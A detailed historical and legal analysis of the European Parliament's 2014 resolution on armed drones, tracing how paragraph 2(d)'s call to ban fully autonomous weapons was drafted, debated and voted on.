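# The European Parliament's 2014 resolution on armed drones and its call to ban fully autonomous weapons

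## What led to the resolution

On 27 February 2014 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on the use of armed drones by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions. An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons and that a person flies remotely. Nearly all of the resolution concerns targeted killing, a state's deliberate killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody. But in paragraph 2(d), according to the official summary, *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014), members called on the EU's foreign policy chief, the member states and the Council to ban the "development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons". They defined these only as weapons "which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention".

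The resolution is a formal statement of Parliament's opinion and is not binding. Parliament can do little more than state its opinion on foreign and defence policy. The governments of the member states decide that policy in the Council, and the High Representative, who in 2014 was Catherine Ashton, carries it out. Parliament can ask the governments for a common position, a policy line that they agree among themselves, but it cannot adopt one. The "ban" in paragraph 2(d) is therefore a request to governments, which would have had to pass national laws or negotiate a treaty to create one.

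The resolution began as separate drafts from Parliament's political groups, the cross-border party alliances in which members sit, rather than as a committee report. Parliament's rules of procedure let these groups table motions to close a debate on a statement by another EU institution. The High Representative's statement on armed drones came before the plenary on 26 February, and members voted the next day. By then, five groups had merged their drafts into one text, the European Parliament's *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014).

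The Subcommittee on Human Rights (DROI) and the Subcommittee on Security and Defence (SEDE), which in 2014 were both part of Parliament's Committee on Foreign Affairs, did the groundwork in the year before the resolution. DROI commissioned a legal study, which its author presented at a joint hearing of the two subcommittees. The study and hearing dealt with drones, while the topic of autonomous weapons came from a separate debate that was only months old.

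### The dispute over drone strikes

The strikes at issue were mostly American. Nils Melzer, the lawyer who wrote the study for DROI, cited estimates that the CIA had carried out about 350 drone attacks in Pakistan between 2004 and 2012 and killed between 2,000 and 3,000 people. Estimates of the share who were civilian bystanders ranged from 20% to 90%. The legal dispute was over whether these killings were part of an armed conflict. In an armed conflict, a state may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Outside armed conflict, it may kill only when nothing else will avert a threat to life, and few of the people on an American target list posed such an immediate threat.

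UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, had been raising concerns about targeted killings and armed drones for years. Philip Alston, then rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a study of targeted killings on 28 May 2010. In September 2013 his successor, Christof Heyns, and Ben Emmerson, the rapporteur on counter-terrorism, each issued a report on armed drones. They presented their reports in New York that October and called on states to be open about their drone use and to investigate alleged violations of the right to life, according to the UN statement republished in Sri Lanka Brief's *Drone attacks* (2013). Parliament's resolution cites all three reports.

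Drones had "barely featured" in the European Parliament until recently, according to *UN expert calls for greater transparency in drone operations*, by the British campaign group UNA-UK. On 6 March 2013 three members, Ana Gomes, Rui Tavares and Sarah Ludford, hosted a briefing with Emmerson and two lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union. *European Parliament Members Speak Out Against U.S. Targeted Killing Program* (Yachot, 2013) reported that it was the first briefing on the American programme. News of a subcommittee hearing followed the next day.

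Barbara Lochbihler, a German Green, and Norica Nicolai, a Romanian liberal, chaired that hearing on 25 April 2013. The fullest account is the Council of the European Union's *Summary record of the meeting of the European Parliament Subcommittee* (2013). The witnesses disagreed on several points. Emmerson argued that drones were not indiscriminate weapons and were often more precise than crewed jets, though he found the Obama administration's legal case incoherent. A representative of the legal charity Reprieve described the harm to people living under the strikes and said that 2 to 3% of killings hit high-level targets. An American academic from Notre Dame argued that government lawyers had set out to justify the strikes instead of assessing them. One of the panellists wrote afterwards, in HuffPost UK's *The EU Needs a United Front on Drones*, that Europe should become a legal and moral counterweight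 to the United States, if only out of self-interest, because European states had already ended up in court over CIA-led abuses.

Gomes, Nicolai, Ludford, Lochbihler, Maria Eleni Koppa and Tarja Cronberg backed the idea of a resolution, and all six signed the joint motion ten months later. Only Charles Tannock, a British Conservative, dissented. He said that the United States had no other means against al-Qaeda, and his group did not sign the motion. An official of the EU's diplomatic service told the meeting that the EU had no formal position on the use of drones. On autonomy, the Council of the European Union noted only Melzer's remark that multilateral organisations should discuss the legal and ethical limits on developing unmanned weapons. That remark and the study behind it are the only evidence linking paragraph 2(d) to this hearing.

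### Weapons that choose their own targets

With a drone, a person on the ground looks at the images and decides whether to fire, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would make that decision itself. Heyns drew this contrast when he addressed the Human Rights Council in 2013. CRIN's *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots* quotes him as saying that drones still have a "human in the loop", while in the newer machines on-board computers "decide who should be targeted".

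Groups had only recently begun to organise against such machines. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which the head of Human Rights Watch's arms division described to RFE/RL as the first major report on the issue. On 23 April 2013, two days before the hearing in Brussels, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Its founding demand, set out in its *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), was a pre-emptive treaty ban on the "development, production, and use" of fully autonomous weapons. Paragraph 2(d) of the resolution lists the same three acts in the same order.

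The UN report that brought the subject into diplomacy appeared in the same week. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, defined lethal autonomous robotics as weapon systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further human intervention". He allowed that such weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. He argued for acting early because governments had first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and had ruled out attacks, then dropped that restraint once the technology promised an advantage. He also argued that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people because they "lack morality and mortality", an objection that better engineering could not remove.

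Heyns called on each state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring, deploying and using these weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework, which a panel of experts should propose. UNA-UK later described paragraph 2(d) as an echo of this call. The two are only loosely alike, because Parliament asked for an outright ban, while a moratorium leaves open what comes after it. The clause is closer in substance to the campaign's position than to Heyns's. The resolution lists his later report on drones among its references, but not his report on autonomous robotics.

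Governments first responded to Heyns's report on 30 May 2013, when he presented it in Geneva. Two dozen states spoke, according to the campaign coordinator's account, *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (Wareham, 2013), which includes transcripts of the statements. Pakistan favoured a ban. The United Kingdom, then an EU member, was the only state to openly oppose one. Its delegate considered existing law sufficient and insisted on a "clear distinction" between drones, where a human selects the target, and autonomous robots. The EU's delegate took no side on a ban, but said that the debate belonged in the UN's arms control forums and not in a human rights body, because international humanitarian law governed such weapons.

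Governments soon took up the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms, such as blinding lasers. On 11 November 2013 the French ambassador who was to chair the annual meeting of its parties proposed three days of informal expert talks on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term diplomats have used since. The parties agreed on 15 November and added a fourth day, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) recounts. They set the talks for 13 to 16 May 2014. The mandate covered only discussion, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed it in *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) as the start of a process that should end in a ban. Parliament voted on its resolution eleven weeks before the talks began.

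### The Melzer study

A study that Parliament paid for linked the debates on armed drones and autonomous weapons. It is the only source the resolution cites whose title covers more than drones. DROI requested it from Melzer, who worked at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and held a chair in international humanitarian law at the Geneva Academy. He presented the study at the April hearing and completed the text on 3 May 2013. It carries a notice that the opinions are the author's own.

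Melzer (2013), in *Human Rights Implications of the Usage of Drones and Unmanned Robots*, sorted robotic weapons by how much control a person keeps:

| Category | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | May navigate, detect targets and guide its weapons | Must order each attack in real time |
| Human on the loop | Carries out the whole targeting process | Watches in real time and can override |
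| Human out of the loop | Searches for, identifies, selects and attacks targets | Has no real-time control |

Melzer then divided the last category in two. He called a weapon "automated" if it could work without human control only in a restricted and predictable setting, and "fully autonomous" if it could do so in an open and unpredictable one. By this measure, every drone in service in 2013 had a human in the loop, and fully autonomous drones did not exist. Melzer expected them to take decades, barring a technological leap. He also quoted a US Air Force forecast that by 2047 machines would be able to make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input, and noted that neither the US nor the UK had promised not to build such weapons.

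Some existing weapons were already close to full autonomy. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, such as the American C-RAM and the German Mantis, must detect, evaluate and fire within seconds. A person nominally supervises them, but Melzer observed that in practice they work only in fully automatic mode, because nobody can review the decision in the time available. He concluded more generally that a human "on the loop" may have a veto but no real chance to use it, a difficulty Heyns also raised.

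The study's central legal argument was that fully autonomous drones would be indiscriminate weapons. No treaty banned drones as such, whether remotely controlled or autonomous, so Melzer applied the general rule against weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the law requires. He found that remotely piloted drones comply with this rule, and that when they kill civilians unlawfully, the fault lies with the people who planned and flew the mission. A drone in fully autonomous mode would violate the rule because no machine of the day could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, take precautions against error or judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. Even in the most favourable case, an attack on a large military formation in a desert with no civilians nearby, the drone could not recognise medics or soldiers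 who were wounded or surrendering. Melzer concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a human operator had to control any use of force by armed drones.

Melzer limited that conclusion to "current drone technology", so a machine that could do all these things would meet the requirements. William Boothby, whose book on the law of targeting Melzer cites, thought that autonomous attacks might be lawful even before then, in narrowly defined circumstances. The argument therefore supports keeping humans in control for now more strongly than it supports a permanent ban.

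Melzer also addressed the concern that no one would be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. A state might plead *force majeure*, the rule that excuses a breach of international law when an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond the state's control caused it. He rejected this defence for any malfunction that the state could reasonably have foreseen, and held that autonomy does not make a weapon an independent agent for which the state bears no responsibility. He left open whether a truly unforeseeable software fault could qualify.

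His recommendations were cautious and did not include an outright ban. He listed which levels of autonomy the law would permit as an unsettled question. He recommended that the EU make openness and accountability about new weapons a declared priority of its foreign policy, and hold its own members to the same standard. He also wanted it to start talks among governments, with expert meetings, on the law for existing drones and the limits for "increasingly autonomous" systems, and to use any resulting consensus to work towards a binding treaty or a voluntary code restricting certain weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots nonetheless highlighted his finding on human control and his proposal for intergovernmental talks in its synopsis of the study, *European Parliament report on “Human rights implications of the usage of drones”* (2013), dated 12 June. Parliament went further than its own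 expert by asking for a prohibition, in paragraph 2(d) of the resolution, before the talks he wanted had begun.

### The European drone plan

A plan to build drones in Europe prompted Parliament's vote in February 2014. France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland, Greece and the Netherlands had signed a letter of intent with the European Defence Agency, the EU body for cooperation on military equipment, asking it to study joint production of a medium-altitude, long-endurance aircraft, the same class as the American Predator and Reaper. Members who signed Parliament's joint motion pointed out that such an aircraft could strike military targets or watch for migrant boats in the Mediterranean. On 19 and 20 December 2013 the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, adopted conclusions on preparing a programme for a new generation of these aircraft.

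A day before that summit, the Dutch politicians Klaver and Segers (2013), in *Motie van de leden Klaver en Segers*, also asked their government to press for common European norms on armed drones. They argued that European leaders were about to promote European drones, and that states could use armed ones for illegal targeted killings. Two months later in Strasbourg, Dimitrios Kourkoulas, the Greek minister who read out Ashton's statement, called the aircraft "highly topical, not least because of the conclusions of the European Council", according to the European Parliament's *Používání ozbrojených bezpilotních letounů* (2014), the Czech edition of the debate record.

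The planned aircraft would have had a pilot on the ground, so paragraph 2(d) did not apply to it. But the plan gave the members who had wanted a resolution since the April hearing a reason to seek one then. It also gave them a European target for demands that had previously been directed mainly at Washington. In *Armed drones* (2014), a press release from the day of the vote, the Greens/EFA group says that its members took the initiative and objects to EU research spending on drones.

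## How six draft motions became one clause, and what the clause covers

Six political groups tabled motions on armed drones, dated 24 February 2014. By the next day, five of them had replaced their drafts with a joint motion. These were the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal ALDE group, the Greens/EFA and the left-wing GUE/NGL. Charles Tannock's conservative ECR group kept its own motion. Paragraph 2(d) of the joint motion became Parliament's official position on 27 February.

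### What the groups asked for

The EPP made a narrow demand. Salafranca Sánchez-Neyra, Gahler and colleagues (2014), in *Motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones*, wrote that "decisions to use lethal force taken autonomously by drones should be rendered illegal". Under this wording, a government could still have built a drone able to choose its own targets, as long as a person took every decision to kill. The wording also did not cover robots on land or at sea. The EPP did not say who should change the law.

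The Greens wanted to intervene earlier in a weapon's life cycle. Lochbihler, Cronberg and colleagues (2014), in *Motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones*, asked the EU to "work towards a ban" on the research, development, procurement and export of "possible future fully automatic weapons systems" that could carry out strikes without human intervention. Their list omits use, perhaps because a ban on developing and buying these weapons would already prevent it. They addressed the High Representative, the member states, the Council and also the Commission, which was the obvious body to ask about research because it runs the EU's research programmes.

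ALDE's motion, *Predlog resolucije o pravnem okviru za uporabo oboroženih brezpilotnih letal* (Neyts-Uyttebroeck, Ludford and colleagues, 2014), made the bluntest demand. It called for a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, without describing the weapons further.

The left wanted a broader ban and did not single out autonomy. Lösing, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Proposition de résolution sur l'utilisation de drones armés*, sought an international convention against the use of any armed drone and rejected EU funding for any military research. Such a ban would have covered autonomous armed drones, but not autonomous weapons that do not fly. The ECR did not mention autonomy either, in its case because it supported armed drones. Tannock, Van Orden and Karim (2014), in *Propunere de rezoluție referitoare la utilizarea dronelor înarmate*, argued that drones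 hit enemies precisely and spare civilians, and welcomed national investment in new remotely piloted systems.

| Text | Demand on autonomy | What it would cover | Addressees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP, paragraph 4 | Make autonomous decisions to use lethal force illegal | Drones | None named |
| Greens/EFA, 5(d) | Work towards a ban on research, development, procurement and export | Possible future fully automatic weapons systems | High Representative, member states, Council, Commission |
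| ALDE, 1(d) | Ban development, production and use | Fully autonomous weapons | High Representative, member states, Council |
| GUE/NGL | None, but a ban on all armed drones | Armed drones | Mainly the Council and member states |
| ECR | None | – | – |
| Joint motion, 2(d) | Ban development, production and use | Fully autonomous weapons that enable strikes without human intervention | High Representative, member states, Council |

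The clause in the joint motion matches ALDE's demand, with the Greens' phrase about human intervention added at the end. The joint text also drew on the S&D motion, so the match does not prove which group supplied which words. The ALDE and Green lists also match almost word for word in their first three points, which cover banning extrajudicial targeted killings, keeping member states out of them and bringing armed drones under arms control. The two groups presumably worked from a common draft before tabling their motions, although their demands on autonomy differed.

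The merger strengthened the Greens' wording from "work towards a ban" to "ban" and added production and use. It dropped their references to research, procurement and export, and no longer addressed the Commission. It also dropped the words "possible future", the only sign that the drafters were thinking of weapons that did not yet exist. The EPP conceded more than the Greens, because its members had wanted to regulate which decisions could be left to drones but signed a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, including those that don't fly.

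### From the joint motion to the adopted text

The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2014) record that members adopted the joint motion on 27 February and that the ECR's motion then fell. Paragraph 2(d) was unchanged. The minutes mention no separate vote on it, but they leave separate and split votes to an annex, so members may still have voted on the clause by itself. Either way, the 534 to 49 vote was on a resolution about targeted killing, so it is poor evidence of how many members supported a ban on autonomous weapons.

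One dispute on the floor concerned the clause. Before the vote on Amendment 2, Maria Eleni Koppa asked on behalf of the S&D group to delete its last words, "and to advocate the international prohibition of combat drones". More than 40 members objected, enough to block an oral amendment. The European Parliament's *Utilização de veículos aéreos não tripulados armados* (2014), the Portuguese edition of the record, includes her request.

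The words Koppa wanted to cut are the same, in translation, as the end of paragraph 2 in the motion by Sabine Lösing and colleagues. That paragraph first urges governments to forbid drone operations for targeted killing and to prevent extrajudicial executions. Amendment 2 was therefore very probably the left's attempt to restore its own paragraph. Nine GUE/NGL members had tabled the group's draft, but only Lösing signed the joint motion for the group, and the joint motion contained no ban on armed drones. Koppa presumably wanted to remove the general prohibition so that her group could support the amendment.

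The adopted resolution does not call for a ban on combat drones, so Amendment 2 evidently failed. Had it passed in full, Parliament would have asked for a ban on remotely piloted armed aircraft as well, and paragraph 2(d) would have extended the ban only to autonomous weapons that are not aircraft. Instead, paragraph 2(c) would bring armed drones under arms control, which assumes that states will keep them, while 2(d) would ban fully autonomous weapons.

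The left-wing GUE/NGL group did get one sentence of its motion into the resolution. The European Parliament's *Utilisation de drones armés* (2014), the French edition of the adopted text, has nine recitals, one more than the joint motion. The added one, recital G, repeats a recital of the GUE/NGL motion word for word. It cites Article 41(2) of the EU Treaty, which keeps spending on operations with military or defence implications out of the EU budget.

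Recital G supports a different part of the resolution and has no bearing on autonomous weapons. The official summary, reproduced on the tracking site Parltrack, links it to paragraph 5, where Parliament asks the Commission to keep it informed about EU money for drone research. The recital supports that request only weakly, because Article 41(2) concerns the cost of operations and a research grant is not an operation.

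### A ban without reasons or a definition

None of the other eight recitals concerns autonomy either. They deal with drone strikes, civilian deaths, the law on killing across borders and the planned European drone. Parliament normally gives its reasons in the recitals, so a reader of paragraph 2(d) has to guess why it called for the ban. The only hint is the phrase "unmanned robots" in the title of Melzer's study, which appears in the list of references.

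The clause gives no reasons for the ban, so it is unclear how long the ban should last and which weapons it covers. A ban based on Melzer's legal objection might lapse once machines could tell civilians from fighters, and it would hardly apply to a weapon that fires only at missiles over open sea. A ban based on Heyns's moral objection would be permanent but would cover only weapons that endanger people. Members who signed the joint motion could have held either view, or both.

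The resolution does not separately define "fully autonomous". The words that follow the term, "which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention", could either explain it or add a second condition that a weapon must meet. The grammar slightly favours a second condition, because there is no comma before "which" in the English version or before "qui" in the French. The drafting history favours an explanation, because ALDE had proposed the term alone and the borrowed phrase gives it some content. The choice makes little practical difference, because it is hard to think of a fully autonomous weapon that would not enable strikes without human intervention.

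The change from the Greens' "automatic" to "autonomous" could matter more. It narrowed the ban if the drafters were following Melzer, who kept "fully autonomous" for weapons that could cope with an open setting and called more limited ones "automated", but there is little sign that they were. Michael Gahler, who signed the joint motion for the EPP, told the plenary that its supporters were naturally against "vollautomatisierte Drohnen" (fully automated drones) and that a human, not an algorithm, must judge whether the use of a weapon is lawful (European Parliament, 2014).

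Gahler also spoke only of drones, as his group's own motion had. The Dutch peace organisation PAX read the clause more broadly, as a call for a ban on "killer robots". The wording supports PAX's reading, because paragraph 2(d) refers to "weapons" even though 2(c), directly above it, refers to "armed drones".

Paragraph 2(d) covers only the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also forbids its parties to acquire, stockpile or transfer chemical weapons. Under paragraph 2(d), a member state could buy autonomous weapons from a manufacturer outside Europe and store them, which the Greens' word "procurement" would have ruled out. Dropping "export" weakened the clause less, because a country that may not produce a weapon can export only imported or second-hand ones, although this does not hold for components.

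The largest gap in the clause is research. A laboratory could train software to recognise armoured vehicles in aerial images without developing a weapon in the ordinary sense, and somebody else could later connect that software to a missile. How much of this work counts as "development" is debatable. The French text uses "mise au point" for "development", as do the French titles of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but it uses "recherche-développement" for "research and development" in recital I. This suggests that Parliament meant work on an actual weapon, not the science that precedes it. Paragraph 5 does not close the gap, because it covers only drones and calls only for information and human rights impact assessments from the Commission.

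### What the addressees could do

Parliament asked the High Representative, the member states and the Council to ban these weapons, though their powers to do so were very unequal. Each member state could forbid its own armed forces and companies to develop, make or use the weapons, as Belgium had done with anti-personnel mines in 1995, two years before there was a treaty against such mines. EU law would not have prevented this, since Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives governments wide freedom over arms production where they see essential security interests at stake. Member states could also negotiate a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the Convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block it.

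The Council could not pass a law on the matter, because the EU Treaty excludes legislative acts from foreign and security policy. Under Article 29, it could instead adopt a decision setting out the EU's approach, and national policies would then have to conform. Such a decision could have committed all 28 governments to renounce fully autonomous weapons, or at least to argue for a ban in Geneva. EU governments had set a precedent of sorts in the 1990s, when they agreed on a common moratorium on exports of anti-personnel mines. But a decision of this kind requires unanimity in the Council, and the United Kingdom had openly opposed a ban nine months earlier. As long as it held that view, the Council could not do what Parliament asked. A decision would also have been hard to enforce, since the EU's Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction over foreign policy.

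As High Representative, Ashton could not impose a ban herself. She could put a proposal to the Council, chair the foreign ministers' discussion of it, and speak for the EU abroad where the governments had agreed on a position, but they had not agreed on one about a ban. The treaty required her to consult Parliament on the main choices of foreign policy and to ensure that its views received due consideration, so members could question her about the clause.

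For Ashton and the Council, the Greens' "work towards a ban" described the job better than the verb that replaced it, and would also have pointed to diplomacy. Paragraph 2(d) mentions no treaty or negotiation, although governments had already scheduled expert talks for May. The Neyts-Uyttebroeck and colleagues motion had called for a binding UN convention, but only on the use of drones for targeted killing, and the five groups left that out of the joint text. Paragraph 3 urges the Council to adopt a common position, but only on the use of armed drones.

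In paragraph 2(f), Parliament asks the same three addressees to follow up the recommendations of Heyns, the UN rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. For governments working on a permanent ban, the moratorium he recommended could have been a first step, although the resolution does not cite the report in which he called for it.

### Three weapons against the wording

The Reaper, an American aircraft that British forces were also flying with missiles in 2014, clearly falls under paragraph 2(c) and the request for a common position. It has a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground. It can hold a course by itself and follow a programmed route if it loses its radio link, but paragraph 2(d) concerns strikes, and a person still picks out the target and releases the weapon. If an engineer gave the same aircraft software to find and attack targets alone, it would move into 2(d). The word "enable"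 suggests that 2(d) would apply even if the crew never switched the software on.

A loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, is much harder to classify. Its operators launch it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives at the source and explodes. The operators choose the area, when to launch and the type of target, but nobody approves the particular radar or checks what is next to it. Whether this is a strike "without human intervention" depends on whether the launch counts as intervention.

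If activating a weapon counts as human intervention, the Harpy is lawful under the clause, but so is almost everything else, because somebody has to switch on even the most independent machine. Heyns had avoided this problem by counting only "further" human intervention, after somebody had activated the weapon. Clause 2(d) omits both the activation and the word "further". The clause has much effect only if it is read as including them, and on that reading it bans the Harpy. A defender of the weapon could still argue that a machine limited to one kind of target is not "fully" autonomous, and nothing in the text refutes this.

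The ship's gun is the most awkward of the three, because European navies depended on it. The American Phalanx, which the Royal Navy used, and the Dutch Goalkeeper are rapid-firing guns that protect a ship against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, the gun's radar finds the missile, its computer works out the aim and the gun fires, all within seconds. The crew decide when to turn the mode on and can order the gun to hold fire, but they do not approve each shot. The clause covers the Harpy only if "human intervention" means approving the particular target, and by that test the gun also fires without human intervention.

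There are decent arguments that the clause does not cover the gun. A "strike" usually means an attack on somebody else's position, and shooting down a missile is hardly that. The gun works in a narrow and fairly predictable setting, so Melzer would have called it automated, although he placed comparable guns on land close to full autonomy. The two objections that Heyns and Melzer raised have little force when the target is a missile with nobody on board, but they would have more if the gun mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile. The Greens' phrase "possible future" would have exempted guns already in service, and so would the EPP's limit to drones. The five groups kept neither limit and wrote no exception for defence against missiles. The 534 members probably did not mean to ban guns on their own navies' ships, but until Parliament adopted a fuller definition in 2018, they had to rely on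 governments to read the clause as excluding them.

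## The debate, the vote and the objections

Seventeen members spoke in the debate on armed drones on 26 February 2014. Six of them brought up weapons that kill without a human decision, and all six opposed them, according to the European Parliament's *Stosowanie uzbrojonych dronów* (2014), the Polish edition of the record. The six differed mainly in how much they wanted to forbid. Nobody spoke from the ECR, which later voted against the resolution.

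### What members said about autonomy

Michael Gahler of the EPP supported armed drones but opposed autonomous ones. His group had wanted a resolution on all drone uses, including civilian ones, but joined the other groups in a "spirit of compromise". Gahler called it negligent to give up modern equipment if soldiers' missions suffered, and he saw no danger that EU governments would seek to use armed drones illegally. But he wanted humans to judge whether a strike was lawful, and he thought the groups agreed on this. His objection to handing over that judgement would still allow a good deal of automation in flying, searching and aiming.

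Sampo Terho, a Finn in the Eurosceptic EFD group, which had not signed the joint motion, did not think drones raised any new moral problem. He said a strike by an armed drone was no different in principle from one by a crewed aircraft, as long as a human made the decision. He did not say what would follow if no human did, but his argument depends on that condition, so it does not support fully autonomous weapons.

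The Greens wanted the broadest ban. Barbara Lochbihler told the plenary that "we" were demanding a ban on the research, development and procurement of fully automatic systems that could kill without a human decision. She presented this as part of the resolution, but she was describing her own group's draft, since the joint motion had dropped research and procurement. The Greens kept calling for an end to research after the vote, although they had given up that demand in the negotiations. In the Greens/EFA press release, Tarja Cronberg spoke of a "glaring need" to stop research and development on such weapons.

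Sabine Lösing of GUE/NGL came closest to the wording of paragraph 2(d). She welcomed the majority's agreement that the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons must be banned. She regretted that Parliament would not reject combat drones altogether, and said she would keep working for that. Her Greek colleague Charalampos Angourakis thought the EU had proved itself reactionary because members were discussing the use of armed drones at all instead of seeking a complete ban.

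The Socialists and Democrats were the least consistent. Maria Eleni Koppa said it was unacceptable even to discuss developing fully autonomous weapons. Richard Howitt, a British Labour member, asked Parliament only to "express scepticism about the development of fully automated weapons", although both had signed the joint motion calling for a ban. Howitt did not explain his milder wording. The British government opposed a ban, but this explains little because Labour was in opposition at the time. Ana Gomes, who spoke for the group, did not mention the clause on a ban. She called existing drones "semi-autonomous" and thought this made it more important to test the legality of their use.

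Sarah Ludford, the speaker for ALDE, did not mention the call for a ban either, although her group's draft had contained almost the same demand. "I stress this resolution is about the use of armed drones", she said, and most speakers treated it that way. Those who did discuss autonomy used terms loosely. Gahler, Lochbihler, Cronberg and Howitt said "automatic" or "automated", while Lösing and Koppa said "autonomous". This is further evidence that members did not have Nils Melzer's distinction between automated and autonomous in mind.

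Dimitrios Kourkoulas, the Greek minister who spoke for the High Representative, opened and closed the debate without mentioning autonomous weapons. Greece held the Council presidency, so he also represented the Council, and thus two of the clause's three addressees. The joint motion was dated the previous day, and he had heard six members raise the subject before he gave his closing reply. On the ethics of drones, he said only that human rights frameworks already existed, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and that the EU would check new technology against them.

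In his opening speech, Kourkoulas said, "It is not the technology, but rather its use, that is key." Paragraph 2(d) rests on the opposite view, because it would ban a type of weapon however carefully it was used. Koppa also said that the answer to the problems with drones was to use them properly, but she made an exception for weapons that strike without human intervention. Members who wanted to keep armed drones but ban autonomous weapons had to draw a line between the two, and only Gahler gave much of a reason for where he drew it.

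### The vote by group

The minutes do not break down the vote, because Parliament published roll calls in a separate electronic annex. An unofficial count by group adds up exactly to the official totals of 534, 49 and 10:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 221 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 151 | 0 | 1 |
| ALDE | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| GUE/NGL | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| EFD | 6 | 9 | 2 |
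| ECR | 0 | 31 | 1 |
| Non-attached | 13 | 7 | 6 |

Ruža Tomašić, a Croatian member of the ECR, wrote in her explanation of vote that she had voted in favour, but the count shows no ECR votes in favour. She may have pressed the wrong button, or the count may contain two errors that cancel each other out. Members could also file corrections after a vote.

British members made up the largest share of the opposition, with 15 votes against and 3 abstentions, but 22 of the 40 who took part voted in favour. Those 22 backed a resolution calling for a ban that their own government had openly rejected. Probably few of them saw it that way, since the argument in Britain, as elsewhere, was about drone strikes.

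According to the European Parliament record, 29 members explained their votes, either aloud or in writing. Only two mentioned the ban on autonomous weapons, and neither argued for it. Andreas Mölzer, a non-attached Austrian, wrote that "of course" such weapons had to be banned. Silvia-Adriana Țicău, a Romanian Socialist, listed the ban with Parliament's other demands, in much the same words as the resolution.

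Charles Tannock, whose ECR group had voted against the resolution, spoke first. He defended drones, saying that "there is always overall human control" and that the people in control had to obey international law. He added that the precision of drones served the aim of limiting civilian casualties. He suspected that much of the opposition came from people who were always against Western military action, but he accepted that the law might need clarifying, perhaps through a UN convention. Adam Bielan, a Polish member of the same group, argued that at least 80 countries and groups such as Hezbollah already had drones, so the problem would not go away if European states stopped developing theirs.

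Bielan's argument could also be used against paragraph 2(d), on the grounds that Europe gains little by renouncing a weapon others will build anyway, but he did not make that connection. Tannock's argument could be used to support the clause, because a fully autonomous weapon would lack the human control he relied on. Neither man should be counted as an opponent or a supporter of the clause.

Some members voted against the resolution because they found it too weak. Inês Cristina Zuber, a Portuguese Communist in GUE/NGL, complained that it forbade only extrajudicial and illegal operations and so made the remaining killings appear legal. She did not object to banning autonomous weapons. Pino Arlacchi of the S&D voted in favour, calling the resolution a first step towards the total prohibition of drones, though the text hardly supports that reading. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, another supporter, wrote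 that the resolution opposed the use of armed drones, but it opposes only their unlawful use.

Support for paragraph 2(d) may have been higher or lower than the 534 votes for the resolution, because some members who voted for it may have disliked the clause and some who voted against it may have liked the clause. The votes were also not 534 separate judgements, since groups gave their members lists of how to vote. According to the European Parliament's record of the vote, Gahler asked just before voting began for the EPP's list to be corrected to a plus on the first item. Few members had heard the debate. Krisztina Morvai, a non-attached Hungarian member, remarked during it that only a handful of the 700 or so members were in the chamber, as usual.

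The vote shows that no large group objected to the clause strongly enough to oppose the resolution over it. The EPP had asked for something narrower and could have refused to sign or voted against the whole text, but all 221 of its members present voted in favour. The 37 signatures on the joint motion are better evidence of positive support, because those members put their names to the wording. Even a signature is limited evidence, since Howitt signed and spoke only of scepticism.

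### The legal criticism

Lawyers who objected to the resolution criticised what it said about drone strikes. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war at the US Naval War College, made the fullest case against it in *A Step in the Wrong Direction*, published by Just Security on 7 March 2014. He did not mention autonomous weapons. His general complaint was that Parliament had taken sides in old legal disputes without the precision such a divisive subject required.

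Schmitt objected mainly to the resolution's statement that a drone strike on another state's territory, "outside a declared war" and without the consent of that state or the UN Security Council, violates international law. He pointed out that declarations of war are irrelevant, because whether an armed conflict exists depends on the facts. He also thought that the statement did not allow for self-defence against an armed group based in a country that was unwilling or unable to stop it. He argued that a state may strike across the border in such a case, but only as far as necessary to end the threat. He conceded that the stricter view was not unreasonable and that the International Court of Justice had shown some sympathy for part of it.

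Schmitt also objected that the resolution seemed to require states to investigate any bare allegation of civilian deaths, and that it did not separate their duties to investigate under human rights law from those under the law of war. He disputed its statement that international humanitarian law forbids killing people in "non-belligerent" states. If a neutral country lets one side's fighters operate from its territory, he argued, the other side may in some circumstances attack them there. His quotation left out the word "targeted" from Parliament's phrase "targeted killing", which makes the statement look more sweeping than it was, but his argument would apply to both versions.

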